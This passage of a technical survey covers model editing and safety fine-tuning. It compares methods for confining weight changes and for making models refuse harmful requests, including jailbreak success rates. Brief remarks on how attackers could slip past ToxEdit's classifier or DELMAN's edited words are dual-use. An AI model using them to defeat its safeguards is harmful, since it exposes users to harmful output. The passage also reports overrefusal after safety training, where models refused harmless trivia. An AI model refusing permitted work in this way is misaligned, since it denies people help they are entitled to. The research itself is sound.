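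An engineer can also give a statistical guarantee by sampling new inputs and bounding how often an update changes the model's answer, rather than proving that listed answers stay the same. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) uses such a bound for sets of weight changes that provably preserve all listed predictions.

*Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) applies the idea to updates that are supposed to change some answers. Before training, the developer commits to a description of the inputs that the update should affect. Afterward, the developer runs the old and new models on randomly chosen inputs outside that scope and measures how often their answers differ, a rate Usama and Qadir call leakage. Measuring it doesn't require knowing the right answers.

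Suppose an update changes 2% of answers outside its scope. The chance of seeing no change in 149 random out-of-scope inputs is 0.98¹⁴⁹, or just under 5%. So if none of the 149 answers change, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the update changes less than 2% of out-of-scope answers. Usama and Qadir use a test that remains valid if the developer checks the results continuously and stops early, but it requires 172 inputs with no change.

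The experiments covered models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and used mainly multiple-choice questions. Ordinary updates changed behavior well beyond their target. After LoRA training on medical questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave different answers to 9.9% of the questions outside medicine. Its accuracy on the non-medical questions rose by 1.1 percentage points, so an accuracy test would not have revealed that 7.7% of the answers had switched between right and wrong.

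Across 256 updated models, leakage had a correlation of 0.94 with the KL divergence between the old and new models on out-of-scope questions. This suggests reducing leakage by penalizing that divergence during training, using unlabeled questions in the same format. The penalty reduced leakage from the medical update to between 1.4% and 3.3%, depending on the penalty's strength, but it also removed part of the small gain in medical accuracy. Six such updates to two models passed a 5% leakage test after 200 to 1,750 samples, while no ordinary LoRA update passed.

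This kind of guarantee covers new inputs, which WARP's and FORGE's certificates for listed texts do not. But it holds only if future inputs resemble the sample, and it bounds only an average. One update meant to alter specific facts changed 5.3% of out-of-scope answers overall, but about 90% of the answers about closely related facts. Developers therefore have to test important categories separately.

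The method also fails for open-ended chat. Changing only the batch size, the number of prompts a model processes at once, altered the substance of 21.4% of one model's replies and 11.4% of another's, as judged by a larger model. Tiny rounding differences can change one token, and every later token depends on it. No update passed at the 5% threshold or even at 10%.

Refusal decisions are much more stable than whole replies. On 720 unsafe prompts, changing the batch size altered at most 1% of refusal decisions, and the medical update altered 1.4% to 2.1%. A statistical bound on lost refusals therefore looks feasible, even though a bound on changes to whole replies is not.

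## How does model editing confine a change?

Model editing confines a change to a language model in one of two ways. Some methods alter the weights in a direction that has little effect on how the model handles most other text. Others leave the original weights alone, store the correction separately, and apply it only to inputs that pass a test. Neither approach is proven to work on arbitrary new text, so the first depends on which text the engineer sampled, and the second on how good the test is.

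The main methods date from 2021 to 2024, but researchers still use them as baselines. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) tested MEND, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. *REPAIR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a new method with ROME, MEMIT, MEND and GRACE.

### Keys and values

Most weight-editing methods descend from ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* after testing where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, stores facts. They gave the model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then repeated each run with random noise added to the subject, "Space Needle". Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one internal state at a time to its original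 value. Restoring a middle-layer state at the subject's last token recovered much of the lost probability. Most of that effect came from the feed-forward layers.

A feed-forward layer processes each token separately. Its first matrix and an activation function turn the token's hidden state into a longer list of numbers, k. Its second matrix, W, turns k into the layer's output, Wk, which the model adds to the hidden state. Meng and colleagues treat k as a key representing what the text is about, and Wk as a value representing what the model retrieves about it. In GPT-2 XL, a key has 6,400 numbers and a value has 1,600.

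To make a model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME computes a key and a new value. For the key, it averages k at the subject's last token over several texts that end in "Space Needle". For the value, it searches for a layer output that makes the model complete the prompt with "Paris". The search also penalizes changes to the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the subject as the same kind of thing. ROME then changes W so that the key produces the new value.

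### The update that disturbs typical keys least

Let k* be the edited key, v* its new value, and r = v* − Wk* the required change in output. If Δ is the change to W, then Δk* must equal r. Many matrices satisfy this condition, and ROME picks the one that disturbs a sample of typical keys, k₁ to kₙ, the least. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, write the problem in this form:

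minimize ‖Δk₁‖² + … + ‖Δkₙ‖², subject to Δk* = r

The sum depends on the sample only through the matrix C = k₁k₁ᵀ + … + kₙkₙᵀ, which records how much weight the keys have in each direction. Lagrange multipliers, the standard tool for minimizing under a constraint, give ΔC = mk*ᵀ for some unknown column m, so Δ = mk*ᵀC⁻¹. The constraint then fixes m as r/(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*). The solution is

Δ = ruᵀ, where u = C⁻¹k*/(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

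This matrix has rank one, meaning it is a single column r times a single row u. For any key k, the output changes by r times u·k, the sum of the products of matching entries in u and k. An edit therefore moves all outputs along the same line, each by a distance proportional to u·k. The value of u·k is exactly 1 for the edited key and should be close to 0 for unrelated keys.

In a layer whose keys have two numbers each, let W be the identity matrix, so each key's value equals the key. The edit should change the output for the key (1, 0) by r. If the typical keys are spread equally over all directions, C is a multiple of the identity matrix and u = (1, 0). The output for (0, 1) doesn't change, because u·k is 0. The output for (0.6, 0.8) changes by 0.6r, because this key overlaps with the edited one.

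If the sample has ten times as much weight along (0.6, 0.8) as at right angles to it, u becomes (1, −0.64). The output for (0.6, 0.8) then moves by only 0.09r, but the output for (0, 1), which didn't move before, moves by −0.64r.

### Where a ROME edit can spread

A ROME edit is confined when its key overlaps little with other keys, so it is most likely to affect subjects similar to the edited one. The 	text used to estimate C also matters. Meng and colleagues used 100,000 tokens from random Wikipedia articles. Text that is rare in Wikipedia, such as computer code or a request for harmful help, has little influence on C, so an edit may change the model's behavior more on such text.

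An edit can also affect other facts about the same subject. The key represents the Space Needle, not the question of where it is, so the model retrieves the new value whenever it processes the name. After an edit changed the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, the model described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. However, the edit doesn't change the reverse statement. A prompt that starts with Seattle and asks for its landmark uses a different key, so changing that answer requires a second edit.

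Finally, ROME may take its key from the wrong token. It uses the last token of a name, but when Meng and colleagues traced a question about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the answer depended on "Mitsubishi".

This problem is harder to rule out when the target isn't a fact about a named thing. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME to moral judgments and takes the key from the last token of a phrase describing an action. It uses the editing software's default layer and skips the tracing experiment, so there is no direct evidence that the model stores such judgments in that layer.

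### Thousands of edits at once

ROME edits one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands of facts with a method called MEMIT. Instead of requiring each new value exactly, MEMIT minimizes the sum of two errors, the distance of the edited keys' outputs from their new values and the disturbance of typical keys. If the columns of K₁ are the edited keys and the columns of R are their required changes, the solution is

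Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over the sample, multiplied by a weight the engineer chooses. A typical weight is 15,000, as if the layer had 15,000 old keys to preserve.

For a single edit, this update has the same direction as ROME's but is smaller. In the two-dimensional example with C₀ equal to the identity matrix, the output for (1, 0) moves by 0.5r and the output for (0.6, 0.8) by 0.3r. The smaller update makes little difference in practice. When Gupta and colleagues used both methods for single edits to one layer of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, both scored 92.34 out of 100 overall.

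MEMIT also spreads the change over several consecutive layers, six in GPT-J. The update to the first layer is meant to produce a sixth of the required change, the update to the second a fifth of what is still missing, and so on until the last, which is meant to produce all of the remainder. MEMIT recalculates the keys before each update because a change in one layer affects the inputs of the next. After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, compared with 21.0% after ROME was applied to the same facts one by one.

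MEMIT relies on the same sample to confine its edits, so the same gaps in the sample can let an edit change unrelated outputs. Making thousands of edits adds another risk, because even if each one shifts an unrelated output only slightly, the shifts can add up.

### Protecting sampled keys exactly

ROME and MEMIT try to keep the disturbance of typical keys small, while *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to rule it out. If K₀ is a matrix whose columns are the protected keys, any update Δ with ΔK₀ = 0 leaves the layer's output for all of them unchanged. Such updates use only directions at right angles to every protected key, which together make up the null space. AlphaEdit calculates a projection matrix P that removes everything outside the null space and searches only among updates of the form ΔP. The null-space version of FORGE uses this technique to limit side effects.

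In the two-dimensional example, suppose the engineer protects the key (0.6, 0.8). The row u must then be at right angles to this key, so it is a multiple of (0.8, −0.6). The edited key (1, 0) gets its full change only if u·(1, 0) = 1, so u = 1.25 × (0.8, −0.6) = (1, −0.75). The output for (0.6, 0.8) stays the same, but the output for (0, 1), which the simplest ROME update left unchanged, moves by −0.75r.

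| Update | u | Change at (1, 0) | Change at (0.6, 0.8) | Change at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, equal weight in all directions | (1, 0) | r | 0.6r | 0 |
| ROME, ten times the weight along (0.6, 0.8) | (1, −0.64) | r | 0.09r | −0.64r |
| Exact protection of (0.6, 0.8) | (1, −0.75) | r | 0 | −0.75r |
| AlphaEdit's published formula | (0.39, −0.29) | 0.39r | 0 | −0.29r |

Protection therefore covers only the keys in the sample, and it can increase the disturbance to other keys' outputs. This disturbance is larger when a protected key is close to the edited one. Protecting (0.9, 0.44) instead would move the output for (0, 1) by about −2r. Protecting both (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) would make any edit impossible because no free direction would remain.

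A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which leaves more room for edits that don't affect the sampled facts. But AlphaEdit's sample consists of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, so an edit that has no effect on any of them could still change how the model writes code or whether it refuses a harmful request.

### How the real AlphaEdit differs

An exact null space rarely exists. Gupta and colleagues point out that 6,400 independent keys cover every direction in GPT-2 XL's edited layer, and that editors in practice preserve far more keys than that. AlphaEdit therefore also treats a direction as free to edit if the sampled keys have very little weight along it, meaning that the corresponding eigenvalue of K₀K₀ᵀ is below 0.01. Protected outputs can still change slightly, and a larger update changes them more. The theorem that they don't change at all applies only when the null space is exact.

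AlphaEdit also penalizes the size of the update, so the edited key doesn't get its full change. With the published formula, the key in the example moves by only 0.39r (last row of the table). The shortfall in a real layer depends on the size of the keys and the strength of the penalty.

The method protects earlier edits less strongly than it protects the Wikipedia sample. Its formula only penalizes disturbing knowledge from previous edits, so later edits can gradually weaken earlier ones, although Fang and colleagues write that this knowledge remains unaffected.

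Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, ran the original code on more models and with more edits. After 2,000 edits to each of the three original models, the new answer was more likely than the old one for over 99% of the edited facts, which matches the original results. AlphaEdit mostly failed on two newer models, raising this share from 13% to only 45% in Gemma 2 and hardly changing it in Phi-3.

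Phi-3's combined weight matrices may prevent AlphaEdit from finding the right key. Gemma 2 rescales the feed-forward layer's output before adding it to the hidden state, which could distort the new value. If a key is exactly preserved, its output is the same as before the edit and stays the same after rescaling, so the key is still protected. The rescaling would only prevent the edit from having its intended effect.

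After 5,000 edits, success fell to between 48% and 49% on all four models that Suresh and Hariharan tested at this scale. They suggest that the free directions may fill up. But GPT-J's success rate was back at 98% after 10,000 edits, and they can't say whether the model recovered or the evaluation was at fault, so the limit is uncertain. Cheng and colleagues suggest that later fine-tuning can also easily overwrite an edit in these directions, because the model hardly uses them for anything else.

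### Learning to shape an edit

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced MEND, which confines edits by training small editor networks to turn an ordinary fine-tuning gradient into a more targeted weight change.

For one token, the gradient of a layer's weights is also a column times a row. The row is the layer's input, and the column indicates how the output should change. If an ordinary fine-tuning step on the input (1, 0) moves its output by r, it also moves the output for (0.6, 0.8) by 0.6r, just as the simplest ROME update does. MEND's editor replaces the column and the row with better ones. Like LoRA's thin matrices, these contain far fewer numbers than a whole weight matrix.

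Each training example for the editor contains a new fact, a related prompt and an unrelated text. Training repeats four steps:

1. Calculate the gradient for the new fact.
2. Pass it through the editor.
3. Apply the result to the model's weights.
4. Check the changed model on the related prompt and the unrelated text, and adjust the editor to do better on both.

The editor learns from its training examples which changes stay local, but no formula guarantees that a given edit will do so. An edit unlike those examples can therefore change the model's behavior on unrelated inputs.

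The editor also learns to edit one particular set of weights. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that MEND gets worse as edits move the model away from its original weights, until it can no longer edit the model. Tests by Wang and colleagues are consistent with this. On Llama-3-8B, MEND got 95% of edited answers right with one edit, 24% with 30, and none with 1,000.

According to Meng and colleagues, MEND makes an edit in about a tenth of a second, compared with two seconds for ROME, but its editor first needs hours or days of training. *PropMEND* (2025) keeps MEND's basic design and changes the training objectives so that the model can also use a new fact to answer related questions.

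### Keeping corrections outside the weights

Memory-based methods avoid the problem of overlapping keys by leaving the original weights unchanged. They confine a correction with a gate, which is a test of whether the correction applies to a given input. PatchPro uses an indicator in the same way for images.

GRACE, which Hartvigsen and colleagues published in 2023, keeps a list of hidden states from inputs that needed correcting, each with a replacement output. If a new input's hidden state is close enough to one on the list, the model uses the replacement. Otherwise, it gives exactly the answer it would have given before the edit.

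A narrow gate also misses inputs that need the correction. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B answered 93% of the edited questions correctly after 1,000 edits with GRACE, but only 8% of rephrased versions.

Wang and colleagues' own method, REPAIR, is meant to make the gate recognize rephrasings. It copies the second matrix of a late feed-forward layer and trains the corrections into the copy. For each input, it measures the distance between the copy's output and the original matrix's output. If the distance is above a threshold, the model uses the copy instead of the original. With several copies, it picks the one with the largest distance.

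Suppose the copy in the two-dimensional example contains the simplest ROME update, and r has length 1. The distance is then 1 for the edited key (1, 0), 0.6 for (0.6, 0.8), and 0 for (0, 1). With a threshold of 0.7, only the edited key uses the copy, so the output for (0.6, 0.8) doesn't change. This is the right result if (0.6, 0.8) belongs to an unrelated question, but the wrong one if it belongs to a rephrasing of the edited question. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would make the rephrasing use the copy, along with any unrelated key that has the same overlap with the edited key.

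REPAIR therefore trains each copy to produce large distances for edited questions and small ones for unrelated text. It groups similar edits and trains the model to represent them similarly. It repeatedly checks its edits, deletes the copy with the highest error rate, and trains a new one on the failures.

After 1,000 edits with REPAIR, Llama-3-8B answered 68% of the edited questions and 65% of the rephrasings correctly. REPAIR generalized far better than GRACE but was less reliable on the edited questions, and it changed 11% of unrelated answers, while GRACE changed none.

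A gate can also apply a correction to the wrong question. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an edit was supposed to make the model answer "2006" when asked when an athletics competition started. With an earlier memory-based method, the model still got that question wrong, but gave "2006" as the release date of a television season. One of REPAIR's measures against such errors is to group similar edits. In a test on Qwen2.5, grouping raised the share of unrelated answers that stayed the same from 29.4% to 42.5% but lowered the share of successful edits from 43.5% to 23.1%.

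## Does editing correct unsafe behavior better than safety fine-tuning?

Model editing has beaten safety fine-tuning in several published tests, but those tests used weak versions of fine-tuning and small models from 2023 and 2024. Editing can stop many known attacks using very few training examples. There is little evidence that it damages other behavior less than well-run fine-tuning does, and in one re-test many of the answers counted as safe were gibberish.

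### How safety fine-tuning works

The simplest version of safety fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning, uses harmful requests, each paired with a written refusal. Training minimizes the average of −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives refusal y to request x.

Preference training uses two answers to each request, a safe one y⁺ and an unsafe one y⁻. A common version, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimizes the average of

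−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))])

π₀ is the original model, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the new model favors the safe answer over the unsafe one more than the original model did. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the original. Reinforcement learning from human feedback also penalizes departures from the original model. It trains a second model to score answers, then maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the original model.

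A KL penalty limits average drift, but it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular input. Suppose a model either answers or refuses each of 1,000 requests. If its chance of refusing one of them goes from 1% to 99%, the KL divergence for that request is 4.5, which adds only 0.0045 to the average. If its chance of refusing goes from 50% to 55% on all 1,000, the average is 0.0050. The penalty is therefore smaller for a near-reversal on one request than for a slight change on all of them. Plain supervised fine-tuning doesn't include this penalty.

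### What safety fine-tuning breaks

Safety training can reduce a model's reasoning ability, a loss known as the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the model before safety training. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured it on s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. They trained the model for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions with refusals. One dataset, DirectRefusal, has a short, fixed chain of reasoning before each refusal, while the other, SafeChain, has long chains written by another model.

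DirectRefusal cut the share of harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8%, but average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. SafeChain lowered accuracy only to 56.3%, but it left 30.8% of answers harmful. These averages are noisy because one of the benchmarks has only 30 questions. But DirectRefusal also lowered accuracy on 500 math problems from 91.6% to 48.8%, a drop much too large to be noise. On another reasoning model, SafeChain lowered accuracy on science questions by 8 points without reducing harmful answers.

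Much of the safety tax seems to come from how the training examples are written. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 on the DirectRefusal dataset, and its average reasoning accuracy fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. When they had the model rewrite the examples in its own words before training, accuracy fell only to 48.7%, and the average safety score was 96.3% instead of 99.5%. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning erodes old skills more when it changes a model's outputs more. But rewriting recovered only 3.4 points with another dataset, and accuracy stayed at least 9 points below the original with all three datasets they tried.

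A model can also start refusing harmless requests. If every training example pairs a harmful request with a refusal, the model can fit the data perfectly by refusing everything. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, trained Mistral 7B on such examples. Its score on trivia questions fell from 51.2% to 10.3% after supervised fine-tuning and to 6.1% after DPO. The model had probably learned to refuse questions rather than lost its abilities in general, since its summaries of news articles scored slightly better than before.

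Refusal also shares components with other behavior. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) studied attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in Llama 3 8B. They disabled heads one at a time to find which made false answers more likely and which made refusals more likely. Some heads did both, and suppressing 20 of these greatly increased the success of harmful requests.

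The researchers then shifted the model's internal states in a direction that makes true answers more likely. A mild shift raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 14.4% to 15.6% and raised attack success from 0.8% to 2.2%. A strong shift raised accuracy to 26.1%, but attack success reached 74.8%. An engineer who tested only factual accuracy after such a repair would see an improvement and miss the loss of refusals.

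### Removing the part of a step that does damage

Orthogonal gradient projection is meant to reduce such side effects during fine-tuning. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Like AlphaEdit, the method removes the part of an update that would affect a protected sample, but it protects the model's average loss on general text rather than a layer's outputs.

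If g is the gradient of that loss, a small weight change Δ alters the loss by about g·Δ. The loss therefore stays almost the same if Δ is at right angles to g. The method computes such gradients on small samples of general data and describes their directions by a matrix U, whose columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. It then replaces the safety gradient s with

s − U(Uᵀs)

Suppose a model has two weights, the protected gradient points along (0.6, 0.8), and the safety gradient is (1, 0). Their dot product is 0.6, so the method uses (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48). A small step in this direction leaves the general loss almost unchanged and reduces the safety loss 64% as fast as the original step would.

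The main experiments protect only two directions, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, each estimated from about 200 examples. The method recomputes both directions every few steps because they change with the weights. The table shows scores for Llama 3.1 8B after supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, with 10,000 safety examples. Higher is better in every column.

| Training | Refusing harmful requests (StrongReject) | Following instructions (IFEval) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Short factual questions (SimpleQA) |
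|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 67.3 | 71.1 | 1.9 |
| Standard | 99.9 | 43.3 | 69.0 | 0.3 |
| Standard, with general examples mixed in | 75.7 | 59.2 | 66.7 | 4.1 |
| Gradient projection | 94.5 | 57.7 | 70.0 | 3.3 |

Projection recovered 14 of the 24 points lost on instructions but lost about 5 points of safety. Mixing in general examples recovered slightly more but lost over half of the safety gain. Projection also didn't make the model easier to attack. On Qwen2.5 7B, an attack that searches for an effective prompt succeeded 24% of the time after DPO with projection and 54% after ordinary DPO. Projection requires more computation, which lengthened supervised fine-tuning from just under two hours to almost three.

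The main result is less convincing. Sun, Zhang and colleagues report that the average gain over ten benchmarks rose from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama. This figure averages relative changes, and the original model scored only 1.9% on SimpleQA, so the three-point difference on that benchmark adds 15.8 points to the average, more than the whole improvement. The method's guarantee is also narrow. The researchers acknowledge that it is a local approximation and covers only the chosen reference losses.

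### DINM: one example, one layer

ROME needs a named subject from which to take its key, and a short new answer. A harmful request can be a paragraph of role-play with no clear subject, and many different refusals are acceptable. Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore designed DINM, which edits a whole matrix using one attack prompt, one unsafe answer and one safe answer. It works in two steps:

1. Run the model on the safe and unsafe answers, and find the layer where their hidden states are farthest apart.
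2. Train only the second feed-forward matrix of that layer, for ten steps, to make the safe answer more likely. A KL penalty discourages changes to the answer to one harmless question.

The second step is just a short, narrow fine-tuning run. The single example and the choice of layer make it an edit. The choice of layer matters, since Mistral 7B resisted an average of 67.9% of attacks with a randomly selected layer, instead of 96.6%.

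DINM also ends every user request with a sentence telling the model to answer correctly if the request is reasonable. Adding this sentence without changing any weights raised Mistral's resistance from 46.1% to 71.6%, about half of the total improvement.

The researchers tested DINM on SafeEdit, a benchmark they built from 48 attack prompts, such as role-play scenarios, and 540 harmful questions in nine categories. SafeEdit measures whether an edit made with one question and one attack prompt also works for other questions and attack prompts. A trained classifier labels each reply as safe or unsafe.

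Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that DINM partly erases the source of toxic text, whereas supervised fine-tuning and DPO only bypass it. As evidence, they used a probe to measure how toxic a layer's weights are. DINM lowered this measure by 2.72%, and the other methods hardly changed it. Such a small reduction can't easily explain why almost all attacks on the edited model failed, and the researchers call the mechanism hypothetical. Finding out whether an edit lasts longer than fine-tuning requires training the model further.

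A simpler explanation for part of DINM's success is that the edited model can no longer write coherently. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested DINM on six models and checked the replies for extreme repetition. Unsafe replies almost disappeared, but Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Ministral 8B produced almost nothing except loops such as "Car. Car. Car." A safety classifier labels such replies safe because they contain nothing harmful. Only Qwen2 7B became safer without noticeable repetition. Gentler settings reduced repetition but also stopped fewer attacks.

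Dong and colleagues therefore count both unsafe and repetitive replies as failures. By this measure, with settings chosen for each model, only Llama 2 7B kept improving over ten successive edits.

### ToxEdit: an edit behind a classifier

Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Detoxification*, use a classifier to keep the edit from affecting harmless requests. Their method, ToxEdit, trains a linear classifier to recognize harmful prompts from the model's hidden states, using 4,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts. It tests every layer and selects the one where the classifier works best. It then copies that layer's second feed-forward matrix and trains the copy to make the model refuse. The model uses the copy when the classifier flags a prompt and the original matrix otherwise.

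Lu, Zhou and colleagues measured damage by comparing replies to harmless instructions before and after each edit, on a similarity scale that goes up to 100. On Llama 3 8B, ToxEdit scored 95.4 and DINM scored 3.9. Yet DINM lowered the model's trivia score by less than two points, so a trivia test can miss almost total damage to ordinary conversation.

Without its classifier, ToxEdit was nearly as destructive as DINM, with a similarity score of 6.7, so the classifier is the main reason ToxEdit preserves other behavior. A system that recognizes harmful prompts this reliably could send a fixed refusal without any edit. The edited copy may even be worse than a fixed refusal, because its replies to harmless requests were highly repetitive when the model always used it.

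The classifier is also the weak point, because an attacker who finds a new style of prompt may get a response from the original, unedited model. When the researchers left jailbreak prompts out of the classifier's training data, the defense rate against unfamiliar attack prompts fell from 99% to about 75%.

### DELMAN: tying words to a refusal

*DELMAN* (Wang, Weng and colleagues, 2025) treats a harmful request almost like a fact about a word. It uses GPT-4 to pick out the most harmful word or phrase in each of 200 requests, such as "bomb", and to write five sentences containing it. DELMAN averages the word's keys over these sentences, then searches for a value that makes the model reply "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that." A KL penalty keeps the answer to "What is a bomb?" close to the original. Finally, DELMAN uses MEMIT's formula to write all the new keys and values into two layers.

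The edit often worked for requests outside the 200. Wang, Weng and colleagues found that the keys of harmful words from different categories overlap, so an edit for one word also affects others. The same overlap could affect harmless uses. The KL penalty protects one kind of question about each word, which doesn't include a history student's question about how bombs changed a war. MT-Bench, the main test of side effects, rates replies in ordinary multi-turn conversations out of 10. It is not designed to check harmless questions that contain alarming words.

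### Head-to-head results

The table compares these edits with the fine-tuning baselines in the same papers. For DINM and ToxEdit, attack success is 100% minus the defense rate on SafeEdit, measured on questions and attack prompts that differ from the edited example. For DELMAN, it is an average over three attack methods and four sets of harmful requests.

| Model | Method | Safety examples | Attack success | Harmless tasks |
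|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Original | – | 52.6% | Trivia 55.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | Baseline: supervised | 4,050 | 29.3% | Trivia 54.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | Baseline: DPO | 4,050 | 22.7% | Trivia 50.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | DINM | 1 | 12.6% | Trivia 51.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Original | – | 54.5% | Trivia 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B | Baseline: supervised | 4,050 | 17.5% | Trivia 10.3% |
| Mistral 7B | Baseline: DPO | 4,050 | 8.2% | Trivia 6.1% |
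| Mistral 7B | DINM | 1 | 5.5% | Trivia 42.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Original | – | 68.6% | Trivia 64.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Baseline: one layer tuned | 1 | 6.2% | Trivia 63.0%, similarity 64.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | DINM | 1 | 0.2% | Trivia 63.0%, similarity 3.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | ToxEdit | 1, plus 6,000 prompts for the classifier | 1.3% | Trivia 62.7%, similarity 95.4 |
| Vicuna 7B | Original | – | 82.1% | MT-Bench 6.77 |
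| Vicuna 7B | Baseline: LoRA | 200 | 23.2% | MT-Bench 5.64 |
| Vicuna 7B | DELMAN | 200 | 6.7% | MT-Bench 6.84 |
| Llama 2 7B | Original | – | 23.2% | MT-Bench 6.89 |
| Llama 2 7B | Baseline: LoRA | 200 | 8.6% | MT-Bench 6.90 |
| Llama 2 7B | DELMAN | 200 | 0.1% | MT-Bench 6.31 |

Every editing method stopped more attacks than the baselines it was tested against, but the results on harmless tasks are mixed. On Llama 2, DINM scored lower on trivia than supervised fine-tuning, and DELMAN lost more than half a point on MT-Bench while LoRA's score did not drop.

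However, the LoRA results for Vicuna and Llama 2 look swapped on the seven other tasks that Wang, Weng and colleagues report. Vicuna's LoRA scores closely match those of the original Llama 2, and Llama 2's closely match those of the original Vicuna. If the MT-Bench scores are swapped too, LoRA did slightly better than DELMAN on Vicuna and worse on Llama 2. Either way, LoRA preserved conversation better than DELMAN on one of the two models.

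### Were the comparisons fair?

The fine-tuning baselines could probably have performed much better. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used default settings for supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and trained only on harmful requests. Mistral's collapse on trivia is an expected result of training on such data. Developers commonly add harmless examples to prevent this, and DINM itself includes a penalty based on a harmless question. DINM also had the advantage of an extra sentence in each request, which the fine-tuning baselines apparently lacked.

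DELMAN's comparison is fairer on data, because LoRA trained on the same 200 requests, with refusals written by GPT-4. But LoRA made only one pass through them, or about 25 weight updates, and had no penalty like DELMAN's for changing harmless answers. On one set of requests, LoRA raised the success rate of an attack on Llama 2 from 46% to 50%, which suggests it was poorly trained. In FORGE's comparison, by contrast, much of the damage from fine-tuning came from training for too long.

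Editing may not be unique in needing few examples. DINM used one example rather than 4,050, but Xie and colleagues found that ten were enough for ordinary fine-tuning to make their reasoning model refuse harmful requests. Most of these models have probably already learned to refuse, so a small change of any kind can bring out that behavior.

The attacks were also fairly weak. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, points out that attack success depends on what the attacker can access, how many attempts are allowed, who judges the replies and how the defense is set up. SafeEdit's attack prompts are fixed texts, so they can't adapt to an edited model. Wang, Weng and colleagues used stronger methods that search for a prompt that works on a particular model, but they don't make clear whether they searched against the original model or the repaired one. Only a search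 against the repaired model would test what a determined attacker could do. An attack on DELMAN could avoid the edited words, and one on ToxEdit could search for prompts that its classifier misses.

All the models in the table have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the newest, Llama 3 8B, came out in April 2024. None is a reasoning model like those that lost so much accuracy in the safety tax experiments. Editing might avoid that loss because it changes only one or two layers. It might also disrupt long chains of reasoning even more, since a small early error affects every later step. Testing this would require applying an edit and a well-tuned fine-tuning baseline to the same reasoning model, using harmless examples for both, and testing each repaired version against attacks designed for it.

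## How much other behavior do edits damage?

A single edit usually does little measurable damage to a language model. Thousands of edits ruin most models unless something limits the updates, and even then the model loses some general ability. Smaller losses are hard to rule out because the usual tests are too coarse or too small to detect them.

### Single edits that broke a model

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, found that a single ROME edit could leave a model unable to write a coherent sentence. They tested four editing methods on three models and two standard datasets, applying each edit to the original model. Because running full benchmarks after each of tens of thousands of edits would have taken too long, they measured perplexity on 50 sentences and counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity exceeded 1,000.

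Single ROME edits broke all three models on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 deliberately false statements. This happened with 85 edits to GPT-J, 77 to GPT-2 XL and 21 to Llama 2 7B, or at most 0.4% of the dataset for each model. The worst edit raised GPT-J's perplexity from 50 to 184,391. After that edit, the model's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 61% to zero, and it did little better than guessing on two multiple-choice tests.

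The facts themselves were ordinary. One of the edits that broke GPT-2 XL changed the creator of Minecraft from Microsoft to IBM.

The standard locality test could miss a collapse because it checks only a few short answers to unrelated questions. An edit that changed the maker of Motion, an Apple product, to Microsoft raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 68 to 6,275, yet the model's locality score was perfect. Another edit, which changed Vanderbilt University's location from Nashville to Toronto, left perplexity unchanged but resulted in a locality score of zero.

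### A mismatch in the code

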